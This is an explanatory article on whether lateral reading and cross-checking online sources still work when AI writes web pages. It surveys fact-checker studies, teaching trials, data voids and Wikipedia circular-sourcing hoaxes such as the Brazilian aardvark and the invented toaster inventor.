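# Does cross-checking against the web still work when web pages are written by AI?

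## What cross-checking on the web involves and what it assumes

Cross-checking is the practice of testing a web page, or a claim on it, against other pages. Someone who cross-checks soon leaves the page to find out who runs it and to look at other sources on the same subject. Professional fact-checkers work this way, and schools teach the method. *Intro to Lateral Reading Discussion Questions* (2026), from the American civics-education organisation iCivics, provides questions for a lesson on it.

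Cross-checking helps only if the other pages contain information of their own. When ten pages copy the same mistake, a reader who opens all ten is hardly better off than one who opens a single page. People copied each other's mistakes long before AI, but language models (programs that write fluent text on request) make pages very easy to produce, and different models learn from much the same text. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a language model wrote a page, whether the page is accurate, and whether it is independent of the other pages the reader has open. A generated page can be accurate, and a page written by a person can repeat what other pages copied.

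### A two-minute check

In *Lateral Reading*, a Stanford working paper, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) followed a professional fact-checker, "Checker A", as she judged an unfamiliar site, minimumwage.com. The researchers started her on an article titled "Denmark's Dollar Forty-One Menu", whose writer warned that Danish-style wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs in the United States.

She looked at the article for six seconds, then clicked "About" and learned that the site was a project of the Employment Policies Institute. She opened the Institute's own site in a new tab, but found its bland description of a non-profit research organisation "profoundly not helpful". Just over half a minute in, she opened another tab and searched Google for the Institute's name. She read the snippets, the few words of text under each link, passed over the first four results and chose SourceWatch, a wiki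 about lobbying and public relations. According to its entry, the Institute was one of several front groups that a PR firm had created. The entry also included a quote from a New York Times reporter who had gone there and seen no evidence of an Institute office. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and searched it for the Institute's initials. After just over two minutes, she concluded that the Institute was not a legitimate organisation, and only then returned to the original page.

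She was right. The firm is Berman and Company, which lobbies for the restaurant and hotel industries, and neither site disclosed the connection.

### How historians, students and fact-checkers compared

Checker A was one of 45 people Wineburg and McGrew observed. Ten were fact-checkers at well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, ten were historians with doctorates and college posts, and 25 were first-year Stanford undergraduates. The researchers chose historians because they evaluate sources for a living. Everyone thought aloud while using the live web, and before each task the researchers reminded them that they could do whatever they normally did, including leaving the page.

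In the first task, participants compared two articles on bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional body of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article had an abstract, references and a doctor's name at the top. The second task concerned the website minimumwage.com. In the third, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal costs of *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit against teacher tenure nominally brought by nine school students. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded a group called Students Matter.

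These are the averages that Wineburg and McGrew report:

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of verdict on the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Finding who is behind minimumwage.com, before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who got as far as Berman and Company, hint included | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Quality of answer on who paid for *Vergara* (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
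| Time to find Welch's name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Every fact-checker rated the Academy the more reliable of the two medical bodies. Half the historians would not choose between them, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

The gap came mostly from where people looked. Fact-checkers left the College's page after about half a minute on average. Nine of the students never left it, and the historians and students who stayed judged it by the official-sounding name, the .org address, the layout and the abstract. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the references as a point in the article's favour. Anyone can put all of these on a page for very little money. Wineburg and McGrew call the historians' habit of reading up and down a single page vertical reading. They call the fact-checkers' habit lateral reading, because the new tabs open sideways along the top of the browser.

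*Vergara* was the only task in which the students were quickest. The fact-checkers were slower because they read through the search results before choosing one, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew called click restraint. Checker D spent nearly 20 seconds on the results page. She skipped the first three links, which all belonged to Students Matter, then opened three news articles and Wikipedia, and confirmed Welch's name in the *Washington Post*. Student 17 also gave the correct name, but took it from a site that a teachers' union had set up to fight the case, and stopped there.

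Wineburg and McGrew's study had only 45 participants. They call it exploratory and concede that small samples exaggerate differences. They also chose the sites, two of which had sponsors or causes that a reader would not guess from the page. Leaving the page helps most with sites like these. Besides opening new tabs, the fact-checkers drew on a great deal of knowledge about which outlets were partisan and which were careful, so they knew which results to click. Two of the historians behaved just like them, so the skill isn't limited to one profession. The study doesn't show whether teachers can pass it on to ordinary readers, which later trials tested directly. It was also done on the web of 2017 or earlier, where the fact-checkers could use Wikipedia, SourceWatch and newspaper archives.

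### Caulfield's four moves

Mike Caulfield, who then taught digital literacy at Washington State University Vancouver, was working on the same problem in the classroom. Many colleges gave students checklists, the best known being the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy, purpose). These kept students on the page, looking at the features that are easiest to fake. *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019) gives a short list of things to do instead.

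In the first move, the reader stops before reading or sharing and asks whether they know the site and its reputation. They stop again if the checking has strayed from the original question, and ask what they needed to know. For someone who only wants to repost a story, finding out that the publication is reputable is usually enough.

The second step is to investigate the source, which Caulfield says takes about sixty seconds. Someone watching a video on the benefits of milk should know if the dairy industry made it. He adds that the industry isn't necessarily wrong, and that a Nobel-winning economist isn't always right.

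The third move, finding better coverage, is for readers who care about a claim but not about the page where they found it. If a "Save the Koalas Foundation" publishes an article saying that koalas are extinct, the reader may do best to ignore the Foundation and look for trusted reporting on koalas.

The last step is to trace claims, quotes and media back to their original context. A clip of a fight may leave out how it began, and a news story may misreport the medical paper it cites. Tracing also shows when a page has nothing original to evaluate. In *Go Upstream to Find the Source*, Caulfield (2017) gives the example of a story on the Blaze, an American conservative news site, whose facts all came from another outlet, the Daily Dot. He calls this "reporting on reporting" and sees no point in evaluating the Blaze's page, so he recommends starting with the Daily Dot instead.

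### Checking the source and checking the claim

Caulfield's second and third moves serve different purposes, though teaching materials often combine them. News Literacy Matters, a course site at the City University of New York, recommends lateral reading as a quick check on "any given story, source or organization", without distinguishing among the three. Wineburg and McGrew's definition also combines the two moves, since a lateral reader learns about both a site and its claims.

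Lateral reading, in the narrow sense, means leaving a page to find out from other sources who is behind it and whether it deserves trust. Corroboration means looking for other sources that state the same claim. Earlier work also separates the two. The Digital Inquiry Group's *Civic Online Reasoning*, a curriculum that grew out of research on fact-checkers, teaches students to ask "Who's behind the information?" and "What do other sources say?" as separate questions. *On Verifying the Accuracy of Information* (Fallis, 2004) lists authority and independent corroboration as two of four things to consider when verifying a text.

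Either check can succeed where the other fails. In her two minutes, Checker A found out who was behind minimumwage.com but didn't test the article's argument about wages, prices and jobs, so the article might still have been correct. A newspaper with an excellent reputation may be the only outlet carrying a true story on the morning it breaks. Student 17 did neither check and still got the right name.

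Both checks depend on independence, but of different kinds. For lateral reading, the pages that describe a publisher have to be independent of that publisher. One of the historians, Historian K, did try to read laterally. She searched for the name of minimumwage.com without quotation marks or extra keywords and got a full page of results from the very organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got another such page, and gave up. Checker C, judging the American College of Pediatricians, had better luck with one Wikipedia entry, whose editors linked to a *Boston Globe* story and to reports from two advocacy groups, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the American Civil Liberties Union. It did him no harm that Wikipedia's description was second-hand, because the College had not written it. (Independent of the College doesn't mean neutral about it, and a cautious reader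 would lean on the *Globe*.)

Corroboration also requires the sources to be independent of one another on the particular claim in question. Wineburg and McGrew describe Checker A's last step, opening the radio story, as corroborating SourceWatch, but SourceWatch had taken its quotation from that story, and both relied on one reporter's visit. She had confirmed that SourceWatch quoted correctly, which is worth doing, but she still had only one reporter's account of the missing office. Similarly, the marking scheme for *Vergara* gave full marks to anyone who found Welch's name in a reputable source and in one additional source, and the researchers did not ask whether the second had copied the first. Copying hardly matters for a fact as public as who financed a lawsuit, but it matters a good deal for a health claim or a rumour.

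This is also why opinions differ on how well the method will survive AI. According to a review on an Oregon State University teaching blog, Caulfield and Wineburg argue in their 2023 book *Verified* that gathering context becomes more necessary when "a convincing machine" has written the prose. They are surely right about the first page a reader lands on, because lateral readers never relied on good prose and tidy references to judge it. The method is weaker in the tabs they open next, because the context has to come from those pages, which AI may also have written.

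### Independence, circular sourcing and data voids

Sources are independent when their errors do not share a cause, because neither relies on the other or on a common origin for the claim. Two passers-by who each saw a car jump a red light are independent. If one of them was looking at a phone and heard about it from the other, there is only one witness. Independent sources will often agree simply because both are right.

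The philosopher Alvin Goldman had the same worry about how a layperson should decide which experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers adopt his every opinion, and asks why the number of followers should make the guru more credible. He also argues that hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four merely passed it on. David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that this principle is not true in general, and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. The objection has some merit. An editor who reprints a news agency's report has at least decided that the agency is worth reprinting, which is a little evidence. But it is evidence about the agency's reputation, and the editor still hasn't looked at the event.

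Circular sourcing occurs when one origin appears as several sources, or when a claim ends up being used as support for itself. Tamara Lewis Arredondo's *When Three Sources Are Not Enough* gives the hypothetical example of a student who asks a chatbot about a food additive, reads that it causes digestive trouble, and checks a popular science site, a newspaper and a health blog, which all agree. The blogger had paraphrased the newspaper, the newspaper had summarised the science site, and the science site's writer had worked from a press release about a single study funded by a competitor of the additive's manufacturer. Lateral reading would not have caught this, because the newspaper may have a good reputation, but tracing the claim to its origin would have. The additive may still cause digestive trouble, but the student has only one study's worth of evidence for it, not three as she believes.

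Lewis Arredondo, an instructional designer at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, sets a stricter test for independence than separate reporting, requiring different data, methods and institutional interests. A shared interest can be a shared cause of error, since two studies that the same manufacturer paid for may lean the same way even if the teams never met.

A data void is a search query for which few good pages exist, so poor ones rank high. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term, and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a small place in Texas. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page consisted of automatically generated pages from weather, property and directory services that make one for every town in the country. Those pages were harmless, but anyone who built a new site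 about the town could have easily put it on the first page, and Bing users looked further in fewer than 3% of queries.

Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, shows how a void can mislead a reader who is trying to check something. Hardly anyone had searched for the name until November 2017, when a gunman opened fire in a Baptist church there. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were tying the town and then the gunman's name to "Antifa", the far-left movement, knowing that search engines had almost nothing else to show. *Newsweek* then ran a headline attributing the story to far-right media. Search engines cut long headlines short, so the results page showed only "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders…". Someone who had seen the rumour on Twitter and searched for better coverage would have found it again under the name of a national magazine.

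## Whether lateral reading helps people judge sources

Wineburg and McGrew watched people who were already good at checking. To test whether the skill can be taught, researchers run controlled trials in which some people get lessons and others don't. The trials so far suggest that lessons help modestly on average, though the gain varies widely between settings. Two recent trials that tested people again after weeks or months found little lasting advantage. In one set of experiments, simply telling people to search made them more likely to believe false news.

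### Sixty-four studies combined

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled the results of 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants in total. Each study tested one of four ways of teaching people to judge how credible a source is. Historical thinking trains students to read documents as historians do, and sourcing trains them to ask who wrote a text, when and why. Multiple document literacy involves comparing and combining several texts. Fourteen of the studies tested lateral reading, the newest approach.

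The studies used different tests, so Fendt and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g. It is the average score of the people who had the lessons minus the average of those who didn't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The pooled result was 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had the lessons did better than about 66% of those who hadn't.

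Lateral reading had the largest effect, 0.55, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for the other approaches. That lead is uncertain, because the comparison with the other approaches gave a p-value of 0.093, which counts as significant only because Fendt and colleagues set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05.

For a teacher with one class, the average effect matters less than how much the effect varies between studies. Fendt and colleagues estimate the average fairly precisely (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.49), but their 95% prediction interval, the range in which they would expect the effect of a new study of the same kind to fall, runs from −0.33 to 1.17. At the bottom of that range, the average student with lessons would outscore only 37% of the students without them, and at the top, 88%. By a rough calculation from the same figures, about one new result in eight would be below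 zero. The prediction interval for lateral reading alone is wider, from −0.34 to 1.44.

A teacher who gives lessons in lateral reading can reasonably hope for some gain but can't count on it, and would struggle to tell afterwards whether the lessons had worked. If one class of 25 had the lessons and another didn't, luck alone could easily move the difference between them by half a standard deviation in either direction, which is more than the average effect of the lessons.

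Lessons may work better when people can search the open web and when teaching lasts longer. In the eight studies that let people search the open web during lessons, the effect was 0.55, compared with 0.38 where lessons used no digital technology. Among lateral reading studies, each extra 100 minutes of teaching was associated with an increase of about 0.10 in the effect. These comparisons are only suggestive because the studies also differed in other ways.

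The pooled effect of 0.42 also combines different outcomes. The effect was about 0.5 on how people searched and on what they knew about sources, but only 0.29 on whether they judged a source's credibility correctly. Some studies gave the lowest mark to students who reached the right verdict without using the strategy. Part of the pooled effect therefore reflects students using the strategy they had just been taught, which has some value but doesn't mean they were right more often.

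The figure may also be inflated because failed studies went unpublished. One correction for this lowered the overall effect to 0.36. Another method estimated that only 16% of all the tests researchers had run would have reached statistical significance, yet 51% of the results in the collection did. Such a gap usually suggests that successes were more likely to be published. Fendt and colleagues interpret their checks more favourably and conclude that publication bias is unlikely. They also excluded studies that taught people only to check claims, so the meta-analysis is about judging sources and provides little evidence about corroboration.

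### Courses that produced clear gains

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, studied a first-year civics course at a large public university in the north-eastern United States. The same four instructors taught sections with lateral reading lessons (136 students) and ordinary sections (94 students). The lessons drew on the four moves developed by Caulfield, a co-author of the paper. Students in those sections spent three classes learning the moves and practising on images, news stories and blog posts, then three more checking online content about immigration. They also had three homework assignments.

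At the end, students who had taken the lessons were more likely than the others to read laterally and correctly evaluate what they had found. Those who attempted more of the homework responded better to the lessons. Students who still didn't read laterally at the end had trusted Wikipedia more at the start than those who did, which is odd because the course recommends Wikipedia for looking up a source. The final test came only about two weeks after the last lesson, and Brodsky and colleagues call for more research on whether the improvement lasts.

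*Measuring what matters*, a paper in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, shows more of what students do when they check. During the 2021–22 school year, one biology teacher gave ninth-graders (aged about 14) five hour-long lessons. Before and after the lessons, the students judged a website about climate change and could look anywhere online for help. One of the sites belonged to Friends of Science, which argues that humans aren't responsible for global warming and receives money from the fossil fuel industry. The group's site has a .org address and references to scientific studies, and its staff have advanced degrees. Before the lessons, 8 of 109 answers showed any attempt to use other sites to find out who was behind the page. Afterwards, 67 did.

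The researchers had no control group, since they were testing their exam questions and not the lessons. But the students' answers show where lateral reading can go wrong after a reader leaves the page. Some students found that Exxon Mobil had funded the organisation and concluded that anything a big company paid for must be credible. Others opened Wikipedia and missed the relevant part. A short course can't easily supply the background knowledge that Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers had.

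Older adults can learn the method too. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) evaluated MediaWise for Seniors, a one-hour online course that taught lateral reading and reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture. The 143 people who took the course had an average age of 67. They judged six headlines beforehand and six different ones afterwards, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 85%. Accuracy rose from 55% to 57% in a comparison group of 238 people who answered the same surveys without taking the course.

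Most of the improvement was on true headlines, where accuracy rose from 52% to 88%, compared with a rise from 75% to 82% on false ones. The gain on true headlines matters because a course that only made people suspicious would improve their accuracy on false headlines but reduce it on true ones, and most of the news people read is true. According to the review *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults*, the course also raised the chance that a participant researched a headline before judging it, from 4% to 71%.

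The design has two weaknesses. First, MediaWise recruited the people who took the course, while the comparison group came from a survey company, so the groups may have differed in motivation as well as training. They already differed by nine percentage points before the course. Second, all twelve headlines came from articles or posts that Snopes, a fact-checking site, had already checked. Anyone who searched had a good chance of finding a verdict, which isn't true of most rumours.

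### Larger trials and smaller gains

Later trials with more participants have been less encouraging. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (*Psychological Science*, 2026) reports a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. It tested lateral reading and corroboration separately. One group learned a lateral reading strategy for telling trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another learned to search for information about a specific claim.

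Both lessons slightly improved discernment, the ability to tell trustworthy or true items from the rest, but some of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. After two weeks every group had improved, including the control group, and the researchers could no longer find a clear difference between them, perhaps because taking the test once was practice. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones. Participants in both lesson groups also seemed to search more, and there was no sign that either lesson backfired.

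Martini, Floris and colleagues tested short lessons with 2,288 students in ordinary classrooms in northern Italy, in *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*. They randomly assigned classes to one of three videos or to a control group. One video, just over 20 minutes long, demonstrated lateral reading and click restraint. Another explained cognitive biases, and the third used inoculation, which shows people examples of manipulative techniques in the hope that they will recognise them later. Students then used their phones to judge whether real Instagram posts about science were valid. The control classes took the same test before seeing a video.

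None of the videos significantly improved students' accuracy. The lateral reading video helped indirectly by getting a small number of students to read laterally or practise click restraint, which was associated with better judgements. Those students may have been more careful to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups would be. The inoculation video made students more sceptical of everything, including sound science. Martini and colleagues attribute the weak results to distraction and uneven engagement in real classrooms. They cite an effect of 0.34 from earlier work on the same approach, where the teaching was presumably harder to ignore.

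Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) describes a Swedish study that compared three kinds of teaching among 459 upper secondary students. Some played Bad News, a game in which pairs of students spread disinformation. Some used the News Evaluator, a 20-minute exercise in judging the credibility of news, followed by a class discussion. Others had lessons on judging sources built into subjects such as history and psychology. Three months later, the students had improved little. Most still had difficulty identifying misleading information, and few used tools such as reverse image search.

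Only part of this teaching resembles lateral reading, so the result is better evidence about short lessons in general than about lateral reading. Thomas Nygren, who led the study, had worked on the News Evaluator for years, and it would have suited him to find that it worked. He concludes that students need to practise regularly and in several subjects.

These results probably differ from the earlier ones for two reasons. Brodsky and colleagues' students had six class sessions and homework, while the Italian students had one video. Large samples also make a lucky result less likely. We still largely don't know whether a longer course would produce a lasting gain, since Fendt and colleagues could name only three studies in their collection that retested people after a delay.

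Results also depend on the choice of test items. In the two experiments of *Unbundling digital media literacy tips* (2026), people saw various tips before rating social media posts, and only tips about the source of a post made them more accurate. The researchers explain that the source was a very good guide to accuracy in the posts they had chosen. A trial that takes its true items from reputable outlets and its false ones from disreputable outlets will raise the scores of anyone who learns to look at the outlet, even though disreputable outlets on the web also publish plenty of true stories.

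### Experiments in which searching raised belief in false news

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested the simpler advice to search online before believing a story. They ran five experiments with people in the United States between November 2019 and late 2021. Each day they picked popular articles published in the previous 24 hours, from liberal and conservative mainstream sites and from low-quality sites. In most of the experiments, participants saw the articles within two or three days of publication, when false stories get most of their readers. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the correct answer.

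Some of the experiments encouraged one group to search and compared it with a group that got no encouragement. In the others, the same people rated an article before and after searching. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who called an article true.

| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
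| 2 | Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Same people before and after, articles at least three months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people before and after, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Separate groups, with Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first experiment, about 30% of people believed a false article without any prompt to search, and prompting them raised that by 5.7 points, or roughly a fifth. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false called it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The third experiment tested whether searching misled people because fact-checks hadn't appeared yet, but giving fact-checkers at least three months made little difference.

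In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in saved the top ten Google results for each search. Aslett and colleagues scored the news sites among them using ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess their reliability. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. When such sites made up at least a tenth of the results, people were more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe it.

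Even people who got the best search results believed false stories about as much as they would have without searching. Aslett and colleagues are cautious about how much bad results affected belief, because the results depended on what each person typed, and people who type different things also differ in other ways.

People's search terms made a large difference to the results. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's own headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of the gap arose because the search found the original article again, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search by headline or web address.

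One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% brought up an unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had no reason to use the full phrase, so people who copied it into their searches hit a data void much like the one around Sutherland Springs.

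### How far that result applies to lateral reading

Aslett and colleagues gave their participants very little guidance. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers looked up the organisation behind a page, which is almost the opposite of pasting its headline into Google. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that programmes such as Civic Online Reasoning give fuller instructions, and their experiments are better evidence against the advice to "do your own research" than against lateral reading. Still, social media companies and government agencies give that brief advice to far more people than will ever take a course.

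In both experiments that compared separate groups, searching raised belief in true articles more than it raised belief in false ones. Based on the fifth experiment's figures, someone who checked 100 articles, 90 of them true, would judge about 13 more of the true articles correctly and one more of the false ones incorrectly. That is an overall improvement, but people probably search more often about stories that look doubtful, and a larger share of those will be false. Belief rose most for true stories from low-quality outlets, and often did not rise at all for true stories from mainstream outlets, which most people already believed. Aslett and colleagues think that designers of media literacy lessons should give particular weight to the increase in belief in false articles.

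Together, the results for true and false news suggest that searching made people more inclined to believe whatever they were checking. A likely reason is that they found other pages that repeated the story and counted them as support. If those pages had only copied the story, the added confidence was unjustified.

There is also some doubt about which articles were really false, because the fact-checkers' agreement with one another scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind. Searching still raised belief in the false ones, but in two of four experiments the effect was no longer statistically significant. Participants also didn't choose what to read. People who had searched without any prompting were also more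 likely to believe false articles, though people who choose to search may differ from those who don't.

*Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, a set of related experiments from the same New York University research centre, also found that encouraging people to search raised their belief in both true and false news. This supports the finding but isn't an independent replication. Evidence from other teams is mixed. The German participants who learned to search for claims didn't become worse at telling true from false. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos, searched online and rated them again, and the average credibility rating for the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment was also about COVID-19 but found the opposite effect, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. Viewers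 in the YouTube study had given the videos low ratings before they searched, and people who already doubt something may search for reasons to reject it.

Teaching people to word their searches better has proved difficult. *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (2025) tested ways to improve the searches people use to verify news, with limited success. People who read the search listings in full did write better queries and get better results, probably because they picked up words that weren't in the article. So click restraint also helps people decide what to search for next. *Seek and You Shall Find* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested giving people guidance while they searched and found improvements on difficult tasks.

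### What people could find when they searched

Many misinformation studies show people headlines or screenshots and ask for a rating. *Measuring what matters* points out that such a test can't show whether someone would leave the page, because participants can't visit other pages. For the same reason, its results hardly depend on the state of the web. Studies that let people search are more realistic, but their results depend on what was on the web at the time as well as on the searchers' skill.

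| Study | What people judged | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aslett and colleagues | News articles, most of them a few days old | November 2019 to late 2021 |
| Moore and Hancock | Headlines that Snopes had checked | September to December 2020 |
| Brodsky and colleagues | Online content of several kinds | Before March 2021, when the paper appeared |
| *Measuring what matters* | Live websites about climate change | School year 2021–22 |
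| Martini and colleagues | Real Instagram posts about science | After January 2023, when recruitment began |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so all but the last of these studies took place before large numbers of people could produce fluent pages on request. None of these trials reports having people check claims against AI-generated pages. Fendt and colleagues recorded whether lessons used the open web, but not who or what wrote the pages people consulted.

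Teaching should still get people to leave a page and check it elsewhere, whoever wrote it. Whether that improves their judgment depends on what they find. In the successful trials, reliable sources were available, such as a Snopes article or a Wikipedia entry that named an organisation's funders. The participants who did worst were those in Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment whose search results included unreliable news sites. The researchers attributed this partly to low-quality publishers reusing one another's stories, which was already common in 2021 and can fill a page of results with one false report.

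## Circular sourcing between Wikipedia, the press and scholarly citations

A reader can find the same false report in many places even when every publisher is reputable. The best-documented cases involve Wikipedia, which keeps a dated record of every edit, so anyone can look up when a statement first appeared. False reports have also spread this way among newspapers, intelligence services and medical researchers without Wikipedia being involved, and those cases are usually harder to trace.

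### How a claim comes to support itself

Circular sourcing through Wikipedia starts when somebody adds a statement to an article without a source. A journalist or author reads it there and repeats it without mentioning Wikipedia. Later an editor, who often doesn't know the person who added the statement, looks for a source and cites the newspaper story in a footnote. A reader who then checks the encyclopedia against the newspaper sees two sources that agree, although the claim came from only one person.

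Circular sourcing is harmful mainly because the newspaper doesn't credit Wikipedia for the claim it copies. If the newspaper had written "according to Wikipedia", the Wikipedia editor would have known not to cite it. The editor usually adds the footnote in good faith, but it makes the claim look better supported than it is, because readers assume that someone has checked it.

The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process in *Citogenesis*, a November 2011 strip of his web comic xkcd. The title puns on cytogenesis, the formation of cells. In the accompanying text, Munroe says he had just read a popular science book, which he leaves unnamed, that based its argument on badly wrong data from Wikipedia.

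In *From Anarchy to Wikiality, Glaring Bias to Good Cop*, a history of press coverage of Wikipedia, Benjakob and Harrison (2020) place the first cases of circular sourcing between 2005 and 2008. In their example, reporters relied on a false statement in Hillary Clinton's Wikipedia article and wrote that she had been valedictorian (the top student) of her class at Wellesley College.

### The Brazilian aardvark

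In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon that lives in the Americas. As a private joke, he added "Brazilian aardvark" as another name for the animal, because he and his brother had seen coatis at Iguaçu Falls in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks, which live only in Africa. About a year later he searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of websites.

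On 21 June 2010 four British newspapers covered a study of exotic animals living wild in the United Kingdom. The *Independent* gave "Brazilian aardvark" as another name for the coati. The *Daily Express* and *Metro* both put the number in Cumbria at about ten, and the *Daily Telegraph* had Brazilian aardvarks in its headline. The matching details suggest that all four worked from the same material, so someone checking the name could mistake them for four independent sources.

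An editor then cited a newspaper article on Wikipedia as the source for the nickname. A University of Chicago Press book used the nickname in 2013, and a scholarly book from Cambridge University Press did so in 2014. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, says the nickname became "reliably sourced through circular reporting".

The name stayed in Wikipedia for almost six years, until Eric Randall told the story in the *New Yorker* in May 2014 and editors removed it. It could be traced to Breves's edit because nobody had used the phrase online before then. Someone who only counted sources in early 2014 would have found plenty that used the name, including two from university presses.

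Names are an odd case, because people can make a name real by using it. In 2007 a Wikipedia editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Another editor removed the statement in 2010, but it came back in 2015 with a source dated 2011. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit. By then it had appeared in several books. Calling a group of rabbits a fluffle today isn't exactly wrong, but there is still no evidence for the claim about northern Canada beyond the edit itself.

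### The Maurice Jarre quotation

Shane Fitzgerald, a 22-year-old student at University College Dublin, wanted to show that journalists use the internet as a primary source. When the French film composer Maurice Jarre died at the end of March 2009, Fitzgerald invented a quotation in which Jarre called his life "one long soundtrack". He added it to Jarre's Wikipedia article late that night, expecting reporters to look in the morning. According to The Irish Times' *Student's Wikipedia hoax quote used worldwide in newspaper obituaries*, Wikipedia's moderators took the quotation down within minutes because it had no source, but Fitzgerald put it back a few more times until it stayed up for more than 24 hours.

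That was long enough for the quotation to appear in obituaries in the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, on the website of *BBC Music Magazine*, and in Indian and Australian newspapers. According to The Signpost's *In the news* (2009), Fitzgerald hadn't expected it to get beyond blogs and minor news sources.

Nobody noticed the hoax for several weeks, until Fitzgerald e-mailed the newspapers himself. He doubted that anyone would have found out otherwise. The *Guardian* printed a correction, which Columbia Journalism Review's *The Wikiback Effect* (2009) reproduced as a warning to other journalists. Fitzgerald said in a report on the news site MyJoyOnline that only the *Guardian* had answered him in detail and with remorse, and that others had treated him as a vandal who was solely to blame. Siobhain Butterworth, the *Guardian*'s readers' editor, wrote that journalists shouldn't use what they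 find on Wikipedia unless they can trace it to a reliable primary source.

Wikipedia's volunteers deleted a striking quotation that had no source, but obituary writers with the same information printed it. By May the quotation had gone from Jarre's Wikipedia article, but *The Irish Times* could still find it in dozens of blogs, websites and newspapers. If an editor had restored it that April and cited the *Guardian* obituary, the edit would have met the demand for a source, even though the obituary had taken the quotation from Wikipedia.

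A reader would have learned little by comparing the obituaries. Identical wording is normally the easiest sign of copying, but newspapers that print a genuine quotation also use the same words. The only way to catch this fabricated quotation was to ask when and to whom Jarre had said it. Fitzgerald's confession was easy to verify because the edit history showed that someone using a computer in Dublin had inserted the quotation at the end of March.

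### The man who didn't invent the toaster

On 6 February 2012, a university lecturer warned a class not to use Wikipedia as a source, citing the example of a friend, "Maddy Kennedy", who had named himself on the site as the inventor of the toaster. One of the students, Alex, replaced that name in the article with the name of the friend sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters. The new version, described in the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, credited MacMasters with inventing the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.

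The *Daily Mirror* soon listed MacMasters's toaster among life-changing British inventions. In February 2013 Alex wrote an article about the inventor, illustrated with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian. Over the years he added increasingly ridiculous details, such as MacMasters's work on lighting for the London Underground. When newspapers or websites repeated these details, he cited them in the article. Alex used the loop deliberately, whereas in most cases of citogenesis the editor who adds the footnote doesn't know where the claim came from.

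More than a dozen books in several languages named MacMasters as the inventor of the electric toaster. The Scottish government's Brand Scotland website gave the toaster as an example of the nation's inventive spirit, and a Scottish primary school held a day of activities in his memory. In 2018 the Bank of England listed him among 989 people eligible to appear on the £50 note, then dropped him after extra checks.

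The hoax was exposed in July 2022, after Adam, a 15-year-old photography student in Kent, thought the portrait looked edited and posted his suspicion on Reddit. He still assumed that MacMasters had existed. Users of Wikipediocracy, a forum for critics of Wikipedia, shared the post, and in less than 24 hours Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion.

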